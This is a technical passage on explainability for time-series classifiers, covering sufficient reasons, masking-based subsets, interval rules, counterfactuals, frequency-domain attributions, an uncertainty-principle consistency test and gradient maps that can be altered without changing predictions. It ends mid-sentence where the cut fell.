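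$$\exists x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin Y\big) \text{ and } c(x) \neq c(v)$$

In the two-window model, let the pattern strengths $a$ and $b$ take any value from 0 to 1. At the input (1, 0.9), each window is a sufficient reason because its pattern alone fixes the label, so flipping the label requires changing both windows. At (0, 0), the label is 0 and raising either $a$ or $b$ to 0.5 flips it, so only the two windows together are a sufficient reason.

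| Input | Label | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 1 | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |
| (0, 0) | 0 | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |
| (1, 0) | 1 | {a} | {a} |

A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. By the duality theorem, the two columns determine each other, because the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise changing the features in the contrastive explanation could flip the class while leaving the sufficient reason intact, which is impossible. Conversely, if a set hits every contrastive explanation, the features outside it contain no complete contrastive explanation, so no change to them can flip the class, and the set is sufficient.

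These definitions require only the range of values each feature may take, so they avoid the baseline that was the weak point in the case for a single attribution. They can also show that a model tests more features than it needs. Marques-Silva gives a decision tree for noughts and crosses in which one input follows a path that tests five squares, although two of them are enough to guarantee the outcome.

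### How many reasons one decision can have

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses a college admissions classifier that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are not high. His admission has two sufficient reasons: the exam with the work experience, and the exam with the earlier application. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she has no work experience and is applying for the first time, so her only sufficient reason is the exam with the grades.

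Greg and Susan get the same label but share no sufficient reason, though all three of their sufficient reasons include the exam. Darwiche and Hirth prove more generally that if a feature appears in every sufficient reason for one decision, and a second input has a different value for that feature, the two decisions cannot share a sufficient reason, even when the class is the same. Susan's high grades appear in every sufficient reason for her label, and Greg's grades are not high. Similarly, an explanation of one patient's diagnosis may not apply to another patient with the same diagnosis.

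They also note that a decision can have very many sufficient reasons. Suppose a classifier reports an arrhythmia when at least 10 of the 20 beats in a recording are abnormal, and all 20 are abnormal in one recording. Any 10 of those beats are then a sufficient reason, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them.

Real data can also produce large numbers of explanations. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, listed the explanations for sequences in six event logs. They used temporal rules, which a sequence either obeys or breaks, instead of a trained classifier. In one of their examples, a delivery robot must charge immediately after any low-battery signal. If the signal comes at the last step of the record, that observation alone is a sufficient reason for the violation, because there is no later step in which to charge.

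In a log of permits, the program finished 312 cases. The median case had 177 sufficient reasons and the maximum was 1,087, although a typical reason fixed only six observations. The program ran out of time on another 1,166 cases, after finding a median of 426 reasons per case. The log records discrete events rather than sensor readings, so these counts don't carry over to ECGs, but they suggest that multiple reasons aren't limited to toy models.

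Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or", and they show that it is unique up to logical equivalence. Greg's complete reason is "passed the exam, and either applied before or has work experience". In the arrhythmia example, it is "at least ten of these twenty beats are abnormal". Someone who wants a single explanation can therefore reasonably reply that the complete reason is one, and that non-uniqueness comes from reporting only one of the sufficient reasons. However, a saliency map cannot show the complete reason, because its colours do not distinguish "and" from "or".

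### Finding sufficient subsets by masking

Checking a condition "whatever values the other features take" is hard for a neural network. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, use a weaker condition that works for any classifier. They hide the features outside the set behind a mask, usually each feature's average over the data, and require the class score to stay at or above a threshold $\tau$. A minimal set that passes is a sufficient input subset. Trying every subset is out of the question, so their algorithm searches greedily:

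1. Start with all features visible. Try masking each one, then permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat until no feature is visible, and record the order.
2. Restore features in reverse order, the last to go coming back first, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored features form a sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset and repeat the first two steps on the remaining features. Stop when the remaining features together score below $\tau$.

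For the input (1, 0.9), with zeros as masks and a threshold of 0.5, masking the early window leaves a score of 0.9 and masking the late one leaves 1, so the algorithm masks the late window first. After both are masked, restoring the early window brings the score back to 1, which gives the subset {a}. The late window by itself scores 0.9, so a second round gives {b}, and no windows remain. With a threshold of 0.95, the algorithm would have stopped after {a}. The number of explanations therefore depends partly on the threshold, which the user chooses.

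The search starts with the full input and masks features, because some features matter only in combination. If the class depends on whether two trends match, revealing either trend alone may not raise the score, so a search that adds features one at a time has no basis for choosing either. But masking one trend while the other is visible lowers the score.

With $p$ features, the first round takes $p(p+1)/2$ model evaluations, or about 65,000 for a 360-step ECG. Finding $k$ subsets takes on the order of $p^2k$ evaluations. Those within one masking step are independent, so a graphics processor can run them together, and the number of successive batches grows only as $pk$.

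The algorithm cannot find overlapping subsets, because each round excludes the features that earlier rounds used. In Greg's case, it would find one reason, exclude the exam, and then have too few features left to secure admission. In the arrhythmia example, it would return two sets of ten beats and miss the other 184,754. Carter and colleagues chose this design to limit computation and keep the list short enough to read. They guarantee that masking all the subsets together takes the score below the threshold, but this is much weaker than listing every sufficient subset.

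The algorithm also returns nothing when the fully masked input already passes the threshold. For example, the input (0, 0) has the sufficient reason {a, b}, but masking both windows with zeros leaves the input unchanged, so the algorithm gives no explanation. Carter and colleagues accept this because it is hard to say what in a particular input is responsible for a default decision. But an ECG classifier's default is quite likely to be "normal", and a doctor might well want to know why a recording got that label.

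### Overinterpretation in image classifiers

Sufficient subsets need not make sense to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the algorithm to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in the masking step, about 50 per image, and replaced the rest with zeros. Three network designs, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, classified the reduced images as accurately as the full photographs. Their confidence was also slightly higher on the reduced images, by 0.035, 0.016 and 0.012 on average. Carter and colleagues call strong class evidence in regions where a person sees nothing meaningful "overinterpretation".

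The subsets were specific to the network that produced them. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On those same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16, where guessing would give 10%. Each network had evidently learned its own sufficient patterns, so there was non-uniqueness both within a model and between equally good models.

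The researchers also trained new networks on the pixel subsets alone, because a network's response to 50 stray pixels might be unrelated to how it handles whole photographs. The new networks lost little accuracy on the subsets of unseen images. Random subsets of the same size were much less useful. The researchers conclude that the patterns are real statistical signals in the dataset.

That inference is only partly convincing. The pixels were selected using the original network, to support the class it predicted. Their positions could therefore reveal the class even if their colours did not, and a new network could learn to use those positions. A fairer test would have to rule this out, for instance by checking whether the positions alone predict the class.

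### Interval rules for time series

*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) presents post-hoc attribution rules (PHAR), a method that turns saliency maps into rules. PHAR starts from LIME or SHAP attributions and keeps the time steps whose attributions exceed a percentile threshold. It then varies the signal at all those steps together, queries the classifier, and looks for an interval at each step within which the predicted class stays the same. The rule joins these intervals with "and".

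Each rule has a coverage, which is the fraction of test recordings that satisfy it, and a confidence, which is the fraction of those recordings to which the classifier gives the same class. A rule is more general than a sufficient reason because it allows intervals in place of exact values, but its confidence is only a measured success rate and doesn't guarantee the classifier's prediction.

Several equally valid rules can exist for one recording, as Mozolewski and colleagues show with a heartbeat from ECG200, a public collection of ECG recordings. They attribute this to correlation between time steps. Besides LIME and SHAP, they use Anchor, which searches for if-then rules directly.

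| Source of the rule | Time steps in the rule | Confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 42 and 51 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 4–6, 10–11 and 22–30 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 16–17, 22, most of 36–56, and the late flat part | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The SHAP rule is about the initial drop and early peak of the heartbeat, while the LIME rule is mostly about the middle and end. They share only step 22. PHAR's "best" option picks the rule with the highest confidence and breaks ties by a fixed order of methods. Here it returns the LIME rule and discards both the SHAP rule and the Anchor rule, which covers ten times as many recordings. If SHAP had been earlier in the order, a cardiologist would have seen a rule about a different part of the same heartbeat.

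The perfect confidence scores are weaker evidence than they seem. ECG200 has 200 recordings and the researchers tested on a quarter of such data, so a coverage of 0.02 is probably one recording out of 50. That recording would be the heartbeat the rule was written to explain, so the rule would be almost certain to match the classifier's prediction for it.

PHAR can also merge rules, but most merging methods would lose the same information. Consider the two-window input with one rule requiring $a \ge 0.5$ and another requiring $b \ge 0.5$. PHAR's union puts all the conditions into one rule, which then requires both patterns although either is enough. Its intersection keeps only the conditions that every rule contains, and here there are none. Joining the two rules with "or" would describe the model correctly, but PHAR is designed to give exactly one rule per recording, to spare the reader ambiguity.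 That is sensible for a busy user, but it means that a single rule is no evidence that the prediction had a single reason.

### Edits that reach another class

A contrastive explanation names the features to change, whereas a counterfactual explanation is the edited series itself. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, survey the methods for time series and describe the usual starting point as a minimisation over edited series $x'$:

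$$\min_{x'}\ \ell\big(x', \text{target class}\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

Here $\ell$ penalises an edit that fails to reach the target class, $d$ measures the distance from the original, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Some methods solve this problem directly. Others search with genetic operations, use parts of real recordings, work on a compressed version of the series, replace whole segments, or combine these approaches.

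These methods can edit the same heartbeat in quite different ways. Native Guide finds the nearest recording from another class and copies a stretch of it into the original. TS-Tweaking adjusts segments that match shapelets. DisCOX replaces a discord, a highly unusual stretch, while Sub-SpaCE runs an evolutionary search for a few short stretches to alter. Latent-CF uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input. It changes the compressed form of the series, and rebuilding the series can then alter every time step a little. All of these edits may change the class, and the choice between them depends on whether the user wants a small, short or realistic edit.

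The duality theorem limits this variety. Any edit that changes the class must change at least one feature in every sufficient reason, because the class stays the same if any reason is left intact. Every counterfactual for the input (1, 0.9) therefore lowers both patterns. A reader who sees such an edit might conclude that the prediction required both patterns, when one was enough. At (0, 0), raising the early window to 0.5 and raising the late one to 0.5 are equally small edits, and a program that returns one of them doesn't show that the other exists.

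Schlegel and Seidl stress that an edit to a time series also has to preserve the dependence between time steps, since an ECG with an abrupt artificial peak is implausible. An implausible edit can still show where the classifier's prediction changes, but it is much less useful to a doctor who wants to know how a healthy version of the patient's heartbeat would differ.

### Subsets that look sufficient by accident

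The view that several explanations are true at once depends on how good the test for sufficiency is. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows that masking can create sufficient subsets that played no part in the original decision. Her example is a hand-written model that rates the taste of a beer from a review. It attaches each word of praise or criticism to the nearest word that names an aspect of the beer, such as taste or smell, and then outputs the score for taste.

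With the review "Tastes good, refreshing", the model can reach its score from "Tastes" and "good" or from "Tastes" and "refreshing". Both subsets are genuine, since "good" and "refreshing" both describe the taste. Carter and colleagues' algorithm would find only one of them, because they share a word. The review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." also has two minimal subsets, "Tastes" with the first "amazing" and "Tastes" with the second. But the second subset is an artefact, because the second "amazing" describes the smell in the full review and appears to describe the taste only when the word "smell" is masked.

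Shapley values do better than the subset test in this case, which is a fair point in favor of attributions. They give 0.42 to the first "amazing" and 0.08 to the second, while the subset test treats the two alike.

The same thing could easily happen with a heartbeat recording. Suppose a classifier reports a pause when two successive beats are too far apart, and the recording contains a real pause near the end. If we keep two ordinary beats from the beginning and mask everything else, including the beat between them, the classifier detects a long gap and reports a pause. The two beats therefore pass the test for sufficiency, although masking created the gap that triggered the label.

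Masking can also hide evidence against a class. Another of Camburu's models adds up the scores for all aspects of a beer, and the review strongly praises the appearance, praises the smell and criticizes the taste. The scores for smell and taste cancel, so the minimal subset contains only the praise for the appearance and doesn't show that the model also counted the complaint about the taste.

Neither problem affects sufficient reasons in the strict sense. Two ordinary beats do not guarantee the label "pause", because a normal recording could contain them too. Praise for the appearance does not guarantee a high total, because the other words could be far worse. Every strictly sufficient set passes the masking test if the threshold matches the model's rule for assigning the label, but many sets that pass are not strictly sufficient.

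### Realistic replacement values

One reply is to fill the hidden features with more realistic values. Carter and colleagues replaced features with either their average values or random draws of the same feature from the data, and found roughly the same changes in prediction, even for neural networks. Zeros changed the predictions more than averages did. The similarity between averages and random draws is some evidence that the choice between them matters little, but weaker evidence that either is realistic, because drawing each time step separately produces a jagged signal unlike any heartbeat.

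Filling the gap with values that fit the visible part of the signal would avoid the jaggedness, and in the pause example it would probably restore the missing beat. But as with Shapley values, this kind of filling can assign importance to a window the classifier doesn't use if its pattern always occurs alongside one the classifier does use, at least in signals as strongly correlated as an ECG.

Another option is to randomly drop parts of the input during training so that the classifier learns to handle missing values. Carter, Jain and colleagues found that this partly reduced overinterpretation, as did averaging the outputs of several networks. Both methods produce a different classifier, so they do not help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

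### Formal guarantees

The stricter reply is to prove sufficiency. A standard procedure starts with every feature fixed at its observed value and tries to release them one at a time. At each step, a solver (a program that searches for inputs meeting given conditions) looks for an input that matches the features still fixed but gets a different class. If none exists, the feature stays free; otherwise, the procedure fixes it again. The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. In the two-window model, releasing the early window first leaves {b}, and releasing the late one first leaves {a}, so even a proven reason depends on the order of release.

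A 360-step ECG needs only 360 such searches, but each one can be very hard. For a neural network, even deciding whether any input produces a given class is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Marques-Silva argues that people overstate this difficulty, since solvers routinely settle logical formulas with millions of variables. He also lists classifiers for which one sufficient reason is easy to compute, including decision trees and monotonic models, whose class can never fall when a feature rises. The two-window model is monotonic, so we can check that the early pattern guarantees label 1 by setting the late one to zero and seeing whether the label stays 1.

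Large networks for time series have no such structure, and listing all the reasons is harder than finding one. In the nearest measurement, by Fionda and colleagues, the program ran out of time on 2,369 of 3,422 cases (69%) across their six logs, even though it was working with explicit temporal rules, which are far simpler than a trained network. For now, it seems unlikely that anyone could list every sufficient reason for a deep ECG classifier's prediction.

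The guarantee may also be too strict. The definition lets the free features take any value in their range, including values that no heart could produce. If changing any single time step to an impossible value can flip the network's label, then each step is a contrastive explanation by itself, and by the duality theorem the only sufficient reason is the entire recording. The explanation would no longer show that either the early or the late pattern is enough on realistic signals. Marques-Silva describes work that limits the definition to inputs that can actually occur. For ECGs, this would require a formal description of every possible heartbeat, which is harder to give than a range of values for each time step.

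## Explanations of one prediction in time, in frequency and in hidden components

Sufficient reasons and attributions both start from a list of features. Time steps are the obvious choice because a classifier receives its input in that form, but some patterns, such as the rhythm a mechanic listens for to detect a worn bearing, have no particular place in the recording.

### Shapes and rhythms

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a series of $N$ values as $N$ complex numbers, one per frequency:

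$$X_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

The size of $X_k$ is the strength of the wave that completes $k$ cycles over the recording, and the angle of $X_k$ determines where in the cycle the wave starts. Frequency 0 holds the mean. In a recording of real numbers, each wave with nonzero frequency appears twice, at $k$ and at $N-k$, except the fastest wave when $N$ is even.

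In a series of 100 time steps, a cosine wave with five cycles is nonzero at 90 steps, but its Fourier transform is nonzero only at frequencies 5 and 95. A spike at one time step has a transform of the same size at all 100 frequencies. A brief shape, such as the sharp deflection in a heartbeat, behaves much more like the spike than the wave.

The wave's energy is the sum of its squared values, and no single step contributes more than 2% of it. Deleting one step therefore hardly weakens the wave, and a time map of a model that detects the wave tends to be faint and spread out. Deleting the two frequency entries removes the wave completely.

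In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) simulated series in which the class depended either on a brief shape or on a hidden property such as the dominant frequency. They applied integrated gradients, DeepLift, KernelSHAP and LIME to recurrent and convolutional networks. The resulting saliency maps failed systematically when a dominant frequency or a trend defined the class.

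The failure on frequencies was not due to weak classifiers. In the extended study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), six classifiers labelled 91–97% of the frequency-defined series correctly, but only 62–93% of the shape-defined ones. Schröder and colleagues knew of no method that could highlight hidden properties after training, and suggested adapting integrated gradients or DeepLift for this purpose. Several such methods now exist.

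### An inverse Fourier transform in front of the model

Frequency attributions do not require a new model. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, give a general recipe for a classifier $M$ trained on raw signals. Compute the spectrum $z = F(x)$, then put the inverse transform in front of the classifier:

$$M'(z) = M\big(F^{-1}(z)\big)$$

The wrapped model $M'$ takes frequencies as input, converts them back into time steps and passes those to $M$, so its output is the same as $M$'s. An attribution method applied to $M'$ gives one number per frequency, and the method doesn't have to use gradients. *FreqRISE* (2024) masks frequencies, converts the rest back into a time series and runs the classifier on it, while *FLEXtime* (2024) learns masks over bands of frequencies.

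Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, had already added the inverse transform as an extra first layer and combined it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time and keeps the total constant. In one test, the label depended on which of four target frequencies a series contained, with a separate label for each of the 16 combinations. A network with 99.9% accuracy must have used all four frequencies, which makes this a better reference than most planted masks. The time map spread the relevance almost evenly over the series, while the frequency map placed 94% of the positive relevance on the right frequencies.

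Their test with spoken digits is even better evidence. They added low-pitched noise to every recording of "zero" and trained a network on the result. The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit, which showed without any map that it relied on the noise. The time map only hinted at this, with some relevance in the silence before and after the word, whereas the frequency map was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

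The same wrapper works for other reversible transforms, and each changes what a value of zero means. Rezaei and Liu also explain models through the differences between successive time steps. In this representation, the flat stretch between two heartbeats is zero whatever its height, which makes it somewhat easier to choose a baseline for an ECG. But *timeXplain* (2020), an earlier framework that applied KernelSHAP to frequencies, warns that a representation unsuited to the model or the data can produce misleading explanations.

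Few users see frequency maps. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) found only one method in the packages it reviewed that produces them from time-series input. That method, by Vielhaben and colleagues, handles a single channel.

### Integrated gradients in other domains

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients to any transform $T$ that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse. With $z = T(x)$ for the input, $\hat z = T(x')$ for the baseline and $s$ for the class score,

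$$\phi_i^{T} = 2\int_0^1 \Re\!\left[\frac{\partial (s \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \hat z_i)\right] d\alpha$$

where the derivative is taken at $\hat z + \alpha(z - \hat z)$ and $\Re$ is the real part. The method needs complex numbers because each Fourier entry has both a size and an angle. When $z$ is real, the formula reduces to ordinary integrated gradients in the new coordinates. Completeness still holds, so a time map and a frequency map with the same baseline have the same total.

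To check the method, Kechris and colleagues built a small network by hand, with one filter for frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another for those above. The time map marked points at regular intervals along the whole series. The frequency map assigned all the importance to either the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz wave, which matches how the network separates waves by frequency.

In their heart-rate example, the network estimates a number rather than a class. Its input comes from a light sensor on the wrist, and arm movements add other rhythms to the signal. When the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the map highlighted the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In a recording with an error of 26.78 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Such a map could warn a user that an estimate comes from movement.

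Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time steps and 9 for random frequencies. This comparison favours the frequency map because a few frequencies contain most of a regular pulse, so deleting them removes far more of the signal than deleting the same share of time steps.

For seizure detection, the useful features are hidden sources. Each scalp electrode records a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. Independent component analysis estimates the sources by unmixing the channels into components that are as statistically independent as possible. In the recording that Kechris and colleagues show, the highest-ranked of 19 components contained most of the epileptic activity, and the components with muscle artefacts received almost no attribution.

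Across patients, keeping only the top component changed the seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when keeping only a random component. Deleting the top component changed it by only 0.18. Since the top component alone nearly preserves the prediction, but deleting it has a limited effect, the other components probably carry redundant evidence.

The third example splits a simulated series into a trend and a seasonal cycle to explain forecasts by TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting model. As the forecast reached further ahead, its error grew from 0.2 to 2.14. Kechris and colleagues attribute most of this to the trend, which the model underestimated by 21%, compared with 5.1% for the seasonal cycle.

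That split depends heavily on the decomposition. The model receives only the sum of trend and season, so its gradient at each time step is the same for both, and their attributions differ only because the two parts have different values at that step. Rezaei and Liu noticed this problem with gradient-based methods and correct for it by removing each part in turn and multiplying that part's attributions by the drop in the classifier's confidence.

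In all these cases the user chooses the components. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) instead looks for components that a convolutional network has learned. The method takes the network's internal activations at every time step, groups similar ones into "concepts", and scores how strongly a concept is present in an input series. The gradient of that score locates the concept in time. To locate the same concept in frequency, the method passes the gradient through an inverse Fourier transform and multiplies the result by the input's spectrum.

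On recordings of faulty bearings, the marked bands included the frequencies engineers use for diagnosis. This is encouraging, but a map can match expert expectations without showing what the network relies on, and Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct ground truth for that.

### The uncertainty-principle test

The time map of a prediction may mark a brief shape while the frequency map marks a single wave. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, by Rezaei, Halev and Liu, proposes a test for whether the two maps can depict the same feature. The test uses Donoho and Stark's 1989 uncertainty principle, which limits how concentrated a series and its Fourier transform can both be. If a series of length $N$ has $N_t$ nonzero entries and its transform has $N_f$, then $N_t N_f \ge N$. In the 100-step example, the spike has a product of 1 × 100 = 100, which is the minimum,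 and the five-cycle wave has 90 × 2 = 180.

Attribution maps seldom contain exact zeros, so the test needs a version that tolerates small values. Scale a map so that its squared entries sum to 1. It is $\epsilon$-concentrated on a set of entries if the squares outside that set sum to at most $\epsilon^2$. The bound becomes

$$N_t N_f \ge N\big(1 - (\epsilon_t + \epsilon_f)\big)^2$$

With $N = 100$ and both values of $\epsilon$ at 0.1, each set holds at least 99% of its map's energy, and the product of the two set sizes must be at least 100 × 0.8² = 64. Maps concentrated on 5 time steps and 2 frequencies have a product of 10. A series and its own transform cannot both be that concentrated, so by the test's reasoning the two maps cannot show the same feature.

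The program sorts both maps by size and goes through every pair $(N_t, N_f)$, which makes 10,000 pairs for 100 time steps. For each pair, it keeps the largest $N_t$ time entries and $N_f$ frequency entries and computes the two values of $\epsilon$ from the remaining entries, so $\epsilon$ does not have to be chosen in advance. If those values sum to less than 1, it checks the bound. A single failure counts as a violation. If no pair fails, the result is inconclusive.

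The theorem counts a wave's two mirrored entries separately, but the frequency maps in *Explanation Space* are half as long as the time maps. If the test uses these half-length maps, it undercounts $N_f$ and makes violations too easy. Doubling $N_f$ in the example gives a product of 20, still far below 64, so the undercount would mainly affect borderline cases.

### Uneven results

Rezaei, Halev and Liu first used synthetic data in which each class had its own 20-step shape and its own dominant frequency, along with decoys that carried no information. Half the training recordings contained only the shape and the other half only the frequency, so an accurate network had to learn both. In test recordings that contained both, either one was enough to identify the class. The table gives the share of test recordings that violated the bound.

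| Network and class | Features present | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, class 0 | Shape and rhythm | 76% | 40% | 0% | 98% |
| ResNet, class 1 | Shape and rhythm | 0% | 4% | 0% | 90% |
| InceptionTime, class 0 | Shape and rhythm | 78% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| ResNet, class 0 | Shape only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| InceptionTime, class 0 | Shape only | 42% | 4% | 0% | 94% |
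| InceptionTime, class 1 | Shape only | 44% | 0% | 0% | 92% |

Rezaei, Halev and Liu explain part of the unevenness by how strongly each network responds to each feature. ResNet's average output for class 0 was 0.59 with the shape alone and 0.77 with the rhythm alone, so neither feature dominated. For class 1 the outputs were 1.70 and 2.75, so the rhythm probably dominated both maps. InceptionTime fits the same pattern under DeepLIFT, with 78% violations where its two outputs were close and 8% where they were not. But this cannot explain why the same InceptionTime recordings that had 78% violations under DeepLIFT had none under integrated gradients.

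The InceptionTime results for recordings with only a shape have a different explanation. DeepLIFT's frequency map had marked a decoy. When the researchers fed the network single waves of varying frequency and strength, a decoy could make it predict one of the classes at some strengths. The map may therefore have correctly marked something the network responds to, even though the decoy does not indicate the class in the data.

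LIME violated the bound in 64% to 100% of recordings in every group, including those with one feature. It limits the number of nonzero coefficients, which makes its maps sparse in both domains regardless of what the model does. In the researchers' example, averaging 100 runs restored the full wave in the time map and removed the violation. They sensibly set LIME's results aside, but those results prove that a violation can come entirely from the explanation method.

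On real data, violations were rare in most classification tasks. For ECGs used to tell adults from newborns, no combination of the five networks and six methods other than LIME had a violation rate above 10%. With InceptionTime on the FordA engine recordings, however, DeepLIFT violated the bound in every recording, while all the other methods except LIME violated it in none.

Forecasting produced many more violations. On electricity demand, integrated gradients violated the bound in 39% to 95% of samples, depending on the network. On stock prices, the rate was 100% for ResNet and InceptionTime and 0% for the other three networks. Rezaei, Halev and Liu suggest that forecasts depend on both the latest value and a seasonal cycle, which would appear in different domains.

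Another example is the light curve of two stars that eclipse each other. The time map marked the two eclipses, and the frequency map gave one wave a large negative attribution. Removing that wave created crests like those of a pulsating star, which belongs to a different class. The wave therefore matters to the shape of the curve, but its role in the prediction is less clear. A negative attribution means that the wave lowered the class score, but one would expect the score to rise if the wave keeps the curve from resembling another class.

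### What a violation shows

As restated in *Functional Donoho-Stark Approximate Support Uncertainty Principle* (2023), Donoho and Stark's theorem applies to a vector and its own Fourier transform. In most pairs of attribution maps, neither map is the Fourier transform of the other, even when the model uses a single feature.

Suppose a model's score is the value at step 20, and the input is the five-cycle wave, which has a peak of 1 at that step. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign 1 to step 20 and nothing to any other step. In frequency, they assign everything to the five-cycle wave, half to each of its two entries, because the value at step 20 comes entirely from that wave. The product of the two counts of nonzero attributions is 1 × 2 = 2, below the bound of 100. A constant signal of 1 would get the same score, so the model does not detect a rhythm, although the frequency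 attributions might suggest that it does.

So a violation does not show that a model uses two features. ResNet did use both in the synthetic data, but the evidence is its accuracy of 84% to 100% on recordings that contained only one of them. The stock-price result could easily be a case like step 20, because a network that just repeats the latest price would violate the bound on any series dominated by its mean, even without a seasonal cycle.

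Plain gradients are the exception. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove that the gradient with respect to the frequencies is the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the input. The two maps are therefore a Fourier pair, and full-length maps cannot violate the bound. In the step-20 example, the time gradient is 1 at one step and the frequency gradient is 0.1 in size at all 100 frequencies, so the product is exactly 100. Rezaei, Halev and Liu speculate that plain gradients never violated the bound because they have no baseline. The theorem is a better explanation, and it implies that the column of zeros in the table is not evidence about the networks.

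For integrated gradients, we can work out exactly how the two maps are related. Let $c_{nk}$ be the part of the value at step $n$ that comes from frequency $k$, so that $x_n = \sum_k c_{nk}$, and let $\bar g_n$ be the average gradient at step $n$ on the path from a zero baseline. The Fourier transform is linear, so a straight path in time is also a straight path in frequency, and both maps use the same average gradients:

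$$\phi_n^{\text{time}} = \sum_k \bar g_n c_{nk}, \qquad \phi_k^{\text{freq}} = \sum_n \bar g_n c_{nk}$$

The time map is the row totals of a single table, and the frequency map is its column totals. The two maps therefore cannot contradict each other, and adding them would count the score twice. In the step-20 example, the table's only nonzero entries are in one row, in the columns for one wave, so both sets of totals are concentrated.

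This relation does not hold for every method. Occlusion in time removes a stretch of the recording, while occlusion in frequency removes a frequency component from the whole recording. The two maps therefore show how the classifier responds to different altered signals, and both can be correct.

The row and column totals do not determine the table, so there is a good case for showing both, as Rezaei, Halev and Liu recommend. Rezaei and Liu had earlier advised showing whichever map was sparsest. Vielhaben and colleagues produce a combined map by cutting the recording into windows and computing a frequency map for each. But on their four-frequency task, the share of positive relevance on the right frequencies fell from 94% for the whole recording to 80% with windows half as long and 36% with windows a tenth as long.

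The table also casts doubt on Vielhaben and colleagues' conclusion that a heartbeat classifier had learned to use the mean of the signal instead of the features cardiologists consider. The network sorts heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the time map highlighted the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope, but the frequency map gave much of the relevance to frequency 0, which is the mean. The mean had the highest relevance in 44.3% of test beats.

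A network that uses only the height of the QRS peak could produce the same two maps. If the peak is 1 and the mean of the recording is 0.3, the mean contributes 0.3 to the peak, and the remaining 0.7 may be spread over dozens of frequencies. The mean would then have the largest single attribution even though the network never computes it. Adding a small constant to each recording would not show whether the network uses the peak or the mean, because it raises both. A better test would change the mean by altering the recording only outside the QRS complex, and check whether the predicted category changes.

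## The view that a saliency map cannot establish how a model behaves

Two networks can give the same class probabilities for every possible recording but produce completely different saliency maps, and constructing such a pair takes one line of algebra.

### Same probabilities, different gradients

Write $f_i(x)$ for a network's raw score for class $i$. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities:

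$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every raw score. A factor $e^{g(x)}$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, but the gradient of each raw score changes:

$$\frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i, \qquad \nabla (f_i + g) = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$$

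Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every class's raw score can make the gradient map look like almost anything without changing any prediction. Suppose a classifier uses only the early window of a recording. Its raw score for "faulty" is $a$, the strength of the pattern in that window, and its raw score for "normal" is 0. Let $b$ be the pattern strength in the late window. Adding $g = b - a$ to both scores gives $b$ for "faulty" and $b - a$ for "normal". The gap between them is still $a$, so the probability of "faulty" doesn't change. But the gradient of the "faulty" score with respect to $(a, b)$ changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the map now marks only the late window, which has no effect on any probability. Integrated gradients and Shapley values computed from that raw score would also credit only the late window.

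*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering VGG19, an image classifier. The alteration strongly distorted heat maps computed from raw scores but did not change those computed from probabilities.

That result also suggests the obvious reply, which is to explain something that $g$ cannot touch. The difference between two raw scores will do, because $(f_i + g) - (f_j + g) = f_i - f_j$. So will the logarithm of a probability, whose gradient is

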